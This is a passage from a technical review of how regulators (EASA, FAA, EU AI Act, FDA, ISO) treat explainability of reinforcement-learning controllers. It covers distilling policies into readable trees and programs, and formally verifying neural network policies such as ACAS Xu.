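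Neither draft was final in September 2026. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) still called it "proposed" in a paper presented to Asia-Pacific regulators the following month. Comments on the November proposal had closed in March, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, was still to come.

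Even final rules may leave applicants unsure how to comply. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA states objectives but has issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

### American and British aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration began with individual projects. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it works in practice. Applicants use existing procedures wherever they can and agree anything new with the FAA case by case. Collins Aerospace, for example, built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a grade D function, because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results, and the FAA approved a way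 of showing compliance on that basis. None of these items explains why the network picks a particular altitude. (Cofer, one of the three who describe the project, works for Collins.)

Under one principle in the FAA's roadmap, certification should show that AI decisions trace back to requirements and that people can understand *or* oversee them. Accepting oversight in place of understanding leaves room for an opaque system with good supervision. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use, and will approve only the learned kind at first. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would seem to qualify in principle, though it would still need a method of compliance that the FAA accepts.

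The UK Civil Aviation Authority's CAP2970 sets out broad principles for AI, including transparency and explainability, but no detailed tests for a network. The authority has also consulted on more specific requirements. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework to fill gaps in the rules for small aeroplanes. The MAA (2025), which regulates British military aircraft, puts more weight on results. It wants confidence in proportion to the risk of failure, and suggests that a system replacing software or a human decision could show that it performs at least as well as existing targets require. This is close to London's argument about drugs and has the same difficulty.

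### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and it covers reinforcement learning because its definition of AI does not depend on how a system was trained. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. The instructions must also cover any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", which allows for a system with no such features.

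Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for signs of trouble, guard against over-relying on it, override it and stop it. Neither article requires a readable model. Annex IV of the Act is more useful for judging a policy because it requires technical documentation of what the system is designed to optimise for. In reinforcement learning, this should mean at least a description of the reward.

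Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The right would rarely help anyone harmed by a physical controller. It excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, and an injured pedestrian could not rely on it either. A sepsis program would usually count as high risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list, so Article 86 would not apply.

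Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The Act leaves those to their own safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA issued its November 2025 proposal in response to that requirement.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The original dates hold unless an amendment has taken effect, so adopters should check the current text of the Act.

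### Medical devices and road vehicles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether there is reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its training data, test it on separate data, report how it performs for different groups of patients, and tell users about its limits. In 2024, the FDA and Canadian and British regulators published principles that list a device's logic among the things to communicate, but only "when available".

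Explanation matters more in deciding whether the FDA reviews a program at all. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. A sepsis program that displayed a dose without its basis would fail this condition, and its manufacturer would have to satisfy the FDA. A program that showed its reasoning might be exempt if it met the other conditions. The law thus partly replaces the FDA's review with review by doctors, which is reasonable only if doctors have the time and knowledge for it.

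The main safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. It grades the hazards and requires stricter development and testing for the worse ones. A policy can steer into danger even when every component works as designed, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from the limits of the intended design. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component, show that its data are suitable, test it, monitor it in use, and argue from this evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explainability can support the argument, but the standard does not require a readable network. As in aviation, a developer using reinforcement learning has to work out what to use in place of a data set.

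| Regime | Who should receive an explanation | Of what | Proof or testing | Reinforcement learning | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 (2024) | Engineers, authorities, investigators; users from Level 1B | The model and its outputs | Evidence on data, performance, robustness and monitoring | Deferred | Guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Users and authorities | Results, limits and assumptions | Detailed specifications for AI assurance | Not yet | **Draft** |
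| EASA Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Users, engineers, authorities, investigators | How the system reached a result, suited to the reader | Stated operating conditions and managed uncertainty | Yes | **Draft** guidance |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | No fixed list | Decisions that people can understand or oversee | Agreed case by case | No specific method | Strategy, not law |
| UK CAP2970 | Depends on the use | Broad transparency principle | No detailed tests | No specific method | Guidance |
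| EU AI Act | Organisations using the system; some affected people | Output, limits, and the system's role in some decisions | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, documentation | Yes, as AI generally | Law, in stages; not directly for aircraft and cars |
| FDA | Users and FDA reviewers | Intended use, performance, limits; logic when available | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Yes, as AI generally | Device law is binding; 2025 AI guidance issued as a **draft** |
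| ISO 26262 | No specific duty for AI | – | Tests and analysis graded by hazard | No specific method | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Depends on the safety argument | Whatever the argument needs | Evidence on data, tests, monitoring and remaining risk | Within its general scope, with little specific guidance | Voluntary specification |

### Meeting the duty on paper

A supplier could meet many of these duties without anyone understanding the system. It could list the people who need explanations, choose a method, produce clear displays and file the documents. The CoinRun researchers' influence map is the sort of method EASA names, but it did not settle whether the coin mattered. In 2017, the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a related worry about rights to explanation in data protection law, warning of a "transparency fallacy" in which people receive information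 but lack the time or expertise to use it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, so a pilot in an emergency does not need a full explanation of the network. It puts evidence of performance first, calling explanation impractical without it, and expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain how the system works. It also says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

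This answer works well for pilots and other users, but less well for engineers and certifiers, who may rely on an explanation as evidence that a policy has no hidden fault. They need to know that the explanation is true. Objective EXP-17 in Issue 02 tells the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no way to show this, although it does so for most of the other objectives on explanations to users. One practical test would be to change the factor cited as the reason for an action and see whether the policy then acts differently. A certifier could ask for this test without inspecting the policy's weights.

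## Using a policy that people can read

A supplier that cannot show that its explanations of a network are true could instead offer a policy with rules simple enough to read. It can get one through distillation, which copies a trained network into a simpler policy, or through direct training, which produces a readable policy from the start. Both methods work well on small tasks, but on harder ones the policy tends to perform worse, grow too large to read, or both.

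### A policy in three lines

In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step the policy receives the car's position $x$ and its velocity $v$, which is negative when the car moves left. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy that scores three actions and takes the one with the highest score:

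$$\text{push left} = 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$

$$\text{no push} = -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630$$

$$\text{push right} = -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$$

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5, and moving right at 0.01. The scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are about 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. In both cases the policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving, much as a person gets a swing going.

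Two examples do not establish that the policy always pushes the way the car is moving, but the policy has only nine numbers, so a reader can work out by hand where that rule fails. At position −0.5, the scores for left and right are equal when the velocity is about −0.009. If the car is rolling left more slowly than that, the policy pushes it right, against its motion, so the rule is not quite accurate.

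### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. Engineers run the trained network, which researchers call the expert, and record its inputs and its action at every step. They then fit a decision tree to the record, as they would for a classifier. When the tree takes control, its small mistakes lead to situations the expert never encountered, so the record contains no examples of how to recover.

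DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by collecting data where the tree actually goes:

1. Run the expert, record its actions and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up which action the expert would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, fit a new tree and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

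DAgger counts all mistakes equally. When a delivery vehicle is crossing open ground, a slightly wrong turn costs it a little time, but the same turn beside the obstacle ends the mission. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore gave each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return if the expert stays in control, and $\min_a Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the worst available action is taken once and the expert then resumes control. The difference is the most return that one mistake can lose. If the two values are 8 and 7.5 on open ground, and 6 and −4 beside the obstacle, the weights are 0.5 and 10. Bastani and colleagues call the weighted method Q-DAgger. Their program for decision trees, VIPER, draws training examples in proportion to the weights, so the state beside the obstacle comes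 up 20 times as often. A small tree has room for only a few tests, and the weighting concentrates them on the states where a mistake would lose the most return.

Bastani and colleagues show the effect with an imaginary corridor. The expert walks left, steps down through an exit just before the left end and collects a prize. There is a slightly smaller prize at the right end and nothing at the left end. A policy of always walking left differs from the expert in only one state, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. Always walking right earns nearly the full prize, despite differing from the expert almost everywhere. Weighting each mistake by the reward it loses therefore favours the policy of walking right, whereas simply counting mistakes favours the one that earns nothing.

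They also prove a limit on how much reward the copy loses. With Q-DAgger, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the task, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. With DAgger, it can grow with the square of the length. Strictly, the proof does not cover decision trees, because it requires convexity, a mathematical property that fitting a tree lacks. The weights also require a $Q$ function, which some experts don't have. For those experts, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives each action. The weight then reflects how strongly the expert favours one action over another, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

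In practice, the weighting allowed much smaller trees. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and end points) for a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still do not perform as well as possible for their size.

### What VIPER's authors proved

The proof that a VIPER tree never loses at Pong concerns a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's motion and the tree's rules as linear inequalities, then used a solver to search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

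They traced the failure to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action and fixed it by adding one question at the top. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its speed stays within set limits. Each check took less than five seconds. This is a good argument for readable policies, because the team could find the fault, repair it by hand and prove that the repair worked.

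The researchers had no mathematical description of the real Atari game, so for that game they could prove only that the tree's action stays the same when its inputs change slightly. This took under three seconds for each of five game states. A verification tool checking a neural network with the same inputs took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

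Their other test problem was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. A tree with a single question got a perfect score, and the solver proved that the pole stays up, though only for ten time steps and with simplified physics. The team also checked for stability, meaning that the pole settles back to upright, and found that neither the tree nor its expert had it. The reward required only that the pole not fall too far. They got a stable tree by copying a conventional controller instead.

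### What happened to 40,000 copies

Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies with behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger to see how readability trades off against performance. The copies included linear policies like the one for MountainCar, decision trees and small neural networks.

Experiments with people would have been too expensive at this scale, so the researchers used two substitutes for simulatability. They measured the time a computer takes to work out an action, to represent the effort of following a single decision, and the size of the policy in bytes, to represent the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of arithmetic and comparisons, because computers do a network's multiplications in bulk, which would otherwise make networks look easier for a person to follow than they are.

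The results broadly agreed with studies in which people tended to find trees easier to follow than networks. But neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean, so a short formula that uses camera pixels would score well.

On classic control problems such as MountainCar, small programs could match the experts. On Atari games and robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the distilled policies often fell short. No type of policy gave the best compromise on every task, and a simpler policy sometimes outperformed a more complex one. An adopter therefore can't assume that a readable policy will perform worse, or know in advance which type will be best.

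Kohler and colleagues also timed formal verification, which took longer for larger networks. They tested only linear policies and networks, so VIPER's timings are still the better evidence about trees.

### Training a readable policy directly

Distillation may lose performance because a small tree cannot express a good policy, or because imitation failed to find one that it can. Training the tree directly avoids the second problem, but it is difficult because reinforcement learning improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tree's yes-or-no questions do not change gradually.

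Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, made the questions soft. Each one gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta^{\top} x - \phi)}}$$

Here $\beta^{\top}x$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs, $\phi$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the answer changes around it. Training can adjust $\beta$, $\phi$ and $\alpha$ gradually. After training, the team turns each soft question into an ordinary one by keeping only the input with the largest weight. In their user study, people found the resulting trees and rule lists more helpful than a neural network and worked with them more efficiently.

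Hardening the questions can ruin the policy, because it discards most of the information learned for each one. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, tested this step on cart-pole, where the average score fell from a perfect 500 to 128. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard questions throughout. The tree picks actions using yes-or-no answers, and training treats those answers as gradual only when calculating the next adjustment. Engineers can deploy the trained tree as it is, so no information is lost in conversion.

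SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes. One tree, for a version of MountainCar, mainly pushes left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive, which is close to the linear policy's rule. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, SYMPOL scored −57, compared with −150 for the best distilled tree and 241 for a neural network. Better training therefore closed some of the gap between the trees and the neural network, but most of it remained.

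Reading a SYMPOL tree also exposed a case of goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the agent had to get around some lava to a goal that was always in the same corner. It solved the task every time, but the tree contained no rule about reaching the goal. The rules it did have kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided lava. The researchers predicted from this that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. They retrained it with random layouts, and with the new tree the agent identified the goal and walked to it. In CoinRun, researchers had to think of moving the coin before they could find the same kind of fault.

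### The wrong paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) restricts the policy to concepts, which are quantities that people can name, so that its inputs are readable as well as its rules. The agents, called SCoBots, list the objects on the screen with their positions and sizes, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and pass these to a decision tree that picks the action. A person can delete a concept before training, or add a reward based on one.

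When the researchers followed the tree's decisions in Pong, they found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so its paddle's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. Copying the opponent therefore works well in the normal game.

They then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. Both their own agents and ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents dropped to about the level of random play. Maps of the screen areas that most influenced the ordinary agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible. SCoBots trained without access to the opponent's position could play whether the paddle was visible or not.

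This is probably the best example of a readable policy revealing something that good scores and a post hoc explanation had not. SCoBots also matched or beat deep networks on all nine Atari games tested, but the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had removed concepts they judged irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards of their own. In Skiing, agents without this help did worse than random.

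### Programs written by language models

A policy can also be a short computer program. Until recently, researchers had to design a special language or template for such programs, and *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that this limits what the policies can express. Language models can now write these programs in ordinary code.

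In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a Python program to play a game. The model revised the program after each episode, using the score and a record of play, for up to 20 episodes. An early program for Pong moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five steps later and made the paddle stop closer to that target. The score rose from −8 to 18, out of a possible 21. Anyone who reads the new rule can see that it follows the ball and not the other paddle.

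The programs outscored a neural network trained for 20 million steps on three of six Atari games and lost on the other three. These scores are from the best episode in each run, which overstates how well a policy with variable results usually does. Revisions often made the programs worse, so the team had to keep the best one found. For simulated robots, the language model writes only a list of quantities, such as joint angles and rhythms, and a search fits the table of numbers that turns them into motor commands. That table is much harder to read than the Pong rule.

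In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of the simulated environment. The agent worked out from the code how actions lead to rewards and wrote a policy as a program that runs without a language model. Across tasks that included grid worlds and team combat in StarCraft, these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less trial and error.

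Hospitals have no sepsis simulator whose source code the coding agent could read. Where only past records exist, the agent can compare its program's actions with the recorded ones, but Zhang and colleagues accept that this does not establish how well the program would do. The AI Clinician had the same problem. Where a simulator does exist, a program written from its code could exploit details that do not hold in the real world, although someone reading the program might spot this.

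An adopter who has a good simulator can try this with very few resources. Ahmed and colleagues needed 120 calls to a language model for all six Atari games. It is therefore now much more reasonable to ask suppliers to compare their system with a readable model, as Rudin proposed.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

Another way to get a readable policy starts from explanations. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs according to what each contributes on average. They calculate these values for many states, group the states by action and find points on the border between groups. A straight line fitted through the matching states becomes the new policy. For one cart-pole network the result was

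$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018,$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. The cart goes left if $f$ is above zero and right otherwise. If the pole leans right, $f$ falls and the cart moves right to get back under it. Less obviously, a cart that is already too far right also gets a push to the right. This tips the pole left, so that the cart can then follow it back. A reader who didn't know the physics might take that for a mistake.

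All three cart-pole formulas got a perfect score over ten episodes. On MountainCar, two of the three scored higher than the networks they came from. A higher score is an advantage if the formula will replace the network. But it also means the formula must be doing something different, which is a reason for caution when using it to explain the network.

Zhi-Hua Zhou described this conflict for classifiers in 2004. Where the original model is wrong, a copy can either repeat the mistake, which keeps its fidelity, or correct it, which improves its performance. Zhou argued that no real application needs a compromise, because people should want performance if they plan to use the copy and fidelity, even to mistakes, if they plan to keep the original.

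Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies the argument to reinforcement learning, where a copy's mistakes also change what it encounters next. In one driving experiment, the largest trees matched the original's action in more than 99.9% of unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Engineers can measure fidelity in the states the network reaches or in the states the tree reaches, and the results may differ. DAgger and VIPER train on the states the tree reaches, which is right for a tree that will replace the network, but a tree meant to explain the network should be accurate in the states the network reaches.

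Bewley criticises the VIPER paper for analysing the tree to prove things about the network. This seems a little unfair, since the paper presents the tree as the controller to verify. It also reports that the original network did not have the fault the solver found in the Pong tree, and that there was no way of knowing whether the network had others. Checking the tree would therefore have given a false alarm about the network, and a clean result could just as easily have given false reassurance.

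How close would a copy have to be for a proof to carry over? Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, worked this out for a team of simulated drones. Their trees matched the networks' actions 97.9% of the time, and the calculated risk of a collision with the trees in control was 0.3%. If a tree and a network disagree in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps and a mission lasts $H$ steps, the worst case is

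$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.021$ and $H = 200$, the last term is 4.2, which makes the limit useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the limit to guarantee a collision risk below the required 1%, the trees would have to match the networks in more than 99.996% of steps.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verified an approximation of the networks, not the networks themselves. They also ran the networks in 10,000 simulated missions and found a collision rate of 0.2%. That is reassuring, but it is an ordinary test result that they could have obtained without the trees.

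### When the tree is too big or its inputs are opaque

The word "tree" on its own promises very little. Size and performance vary enormously between tasks, as results from two of the methods show (higher scores are better):

| Task | Source | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 | 21 | 21 |
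| Half-cheetah, a running robot | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Pendulum | Marton and colleagues | about 50 (average over tasks) | −323 | −191 |
| LunarLander | Marton and colleagues | about 50 (average over tasks) | −57 | 241 |

Nobody will understand how the robot runs by reading a tree of 9,757 nodes. A computer may be able to verify a tree that large, but a reader is unlikely to notice an unexpected fault in it. The drone trees had about 1,800 questions each, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. This is a sensible way to check a known danger, but auditors would no longer be looking for unknown ones.

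Developers can make a policy easier to read by limiting its size. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its job-scheduling programs to a depth of four. Deeper programs could perform better but would be hard to understand, according to the paper. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes distilled trees step by step, so that a reader can follow how each simpler tree came from the last. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) produces compact tree programs that experts can edit. An adopter should ask to see the actual policy and have someone try to predict its actions.

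The inputs to a readable policy are often a bigger problem than its size. VIPER's Pong tree receives seven numbers about the ball and the paddle, not an image. SCoBots and the Atari programs of Ahmed and colleagues get their objects from the tool OCAtari, which in the SCoBots experiments read them almost perfectly from the game's memory. With a real camera there is no such memory, so another program has to find the objects. At present that program is usually a neural network as opaque as the policy that the tree was meant to replace.

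Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poorer detector by hiding 5% of objects and shifting the others by a few pixels. Neural network versions of their agents still learned to play about as well on every game but one. These random errors are fairly mild. A detector that always misses dark obstacles at dusk would be more dangerous, and anyone reading the tree's rules would see nothing wrong.

The delivery vehicle mostly avoids this problem because its range sensors already report distances to things with names. For a car that steers by camera, separating the detector from the rules still helps, because engineers can test the detector on labelled images, as they would any classifier, and read or verify the rules separately. But every conclusion about the rules then depends on the detector reporting the scene correctly, which engineers can't check by examining the rules.

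## Proving properties of a neural network policy

If a supplier's readable policies perform too badly, it can keep the neural network and prove properties of it instead. A trained network is an exact formula, so a verification program can work out what it can and cannot output, even though nobody can say what its weights mean.

The engineer gives the program a range for each input and a description of the forbidden outputs. For the delivery vehicle, the range could cover all readings with an obstacle less than 0.2 metres straight ahead, and the forbidden outputs could be those where both wheel speeds are above zero. The program searches the range for an input that leads to a forbidden output. If it finds one, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If it rules out every input in the range, it has proved the property, even for inputs that tests would miss. If it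 runs out of time first, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

### A small example

Most of these networks use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input, a distance $d$ between 2 and 4, and one output, a speed $y$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3-d), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

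Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes bounds on each unit from the bounds on its inputs. Since $d-3$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of $h_2$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. That range includes speeds above 1.5, so the method does not prove that $y$ stays within the limit.

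This is a false alarm, because a speed of 2 would require $d$ to be 4 and 2 at the same time. It arises because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently. Splitting the range at $d = 3$ fixes this. Between 2 and 3, $h_1$ is always 0 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. Between 3 and 4, $h_2$ is always 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. Together, these two results prove the limit. If the limit had been 0.8, splitting could not have proved it, and the program would have found a counterexample at $d = 2$, where $y$ is 1.

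The engineer can avoid the split by using a straight-line bound. When $z$ is between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, so $h_1$ is at most $(d-2)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(4-d)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $d$ and gives $y \le 1$. The best current programs calculate bounds of this kind and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

### Why exact proofs get expensive

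Each half of the example was easy because one ReLU was off and the other passed its input through unchanged, which left a linear formula. A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off ReLUs. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any problem from a hard class of logic problems into a question about a ReLU network. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve all those logic problems quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Individual networks can still be much easier to verify than the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, delayed splitting each ReLU into its active and inactive cases as long as possible. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined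 which case applied to each of the rest.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks have since become the field's standard test, but they did not learn by trial and error. The designers first used dynamic programming to calculate a table of scores for every piece of advice in every situation. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that each score starts at zero, and a computer repeatedly updates it from the reward and the scores of the situations that can follow. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes training networks to approximate such a table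 in about a thousandth of the space. Results on ACAS Xu therefore show what verifiers can do with networks of this size, but not what faults to expect in a policy that learned by trial and error.

The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network scores five pieces of advice (carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Reluplex proved two properties on 42 networks each, in about 11 hours in total. Under both properties, a network never advises carrying on in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A third property, about a distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output differed from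 the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their programs in a yearly competition, which drew 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 11 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many of the proofs took only a few seconds. The programs ran on graphics processors, so hardware explains part of the gain since 2017. Decision trees are probably still easier to verify, but Kohler and colleagues caution that the software for trees and for networks is too different for a fair comparison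 of timings.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 queries about it, each of which allowed small changes to the pixels of one picture. The same program settled only 123 of 200 queries about vision transformers, image networks of a different design, with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Those queries had a shorter time limit, and the people who set them had removed the easy ones, but the contrast shows that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The delivery vehicle's actor is small, with 78,000 weights, but a property that covers every possible arrangement of the goal, the zones and the obstacle would still be much harder to prove than one about slight changes to a single reading.

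Verifiers also make mistakes. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged does not guarantee a correct answer. In 2026 the competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed program and one from the winner. Another program, ACT, gave ten such answers on other queries and reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. Those proofs may be correct, but the people who set the transformer queries had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

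Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the real hardware. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a certifier could reasonably ask for a safety margin and for the same result from two unrelated verifiers.

### Tests on trained agents

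*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses verification to choose among many policies trained by reinforcement learning to steer a robot to a target without a map. It rejects policies that could collide or loop endlessly, and experiments with a real robot confirmed that the rejected policies were flawed. This may be the most practical use of verification for developers, because they can easily retrain a policy and keep the version that passes.

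A yes-or-no answer on whether a property holds is less useful when every version of a policy has some fault. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods that map the whole region of inputs for which a policy picks an unsafe action. The comparison uses agents trained on simulated tasks, including the spacecraft-landing game LunarLander and Dubins rejoin, in which one aircraft must rejoin another in formation.

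| Task | Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 seconds |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 seconds |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

RF-ProVe is faster because it gives only a probabilistic guarantee. On a small collision-avoidance network, an exact method found the entire region but took almost two hours, while PREMAP found 91% of it in 13 seconds. Engineers can use such a map to collect more training data where the policy is weak, or to decide where another controller should take over. They should not treat the rest of the input range as safe, since these maps miss up to a quarter of the unsafe region.

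### From one step to many

All these results concern a single decision, so they do not show that an aircraft avoids a collision, which depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft move. Reluplex had proved several sensible properties of the ACAS Xu prototype networks, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed complete encounters and found that the same prototype could let aircraft collide, even when sensors were perfect and the other aircraft flew straight.

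To prove something about many steps, engineers need a description of how the world responds, and they analyse the policy and the world together as a closed loop. Suppose a vehicle is $d$ metres from a wall, and at each step its policy moves it forward by half of $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1)$. Its next distance is

$$d' = d - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1).$$

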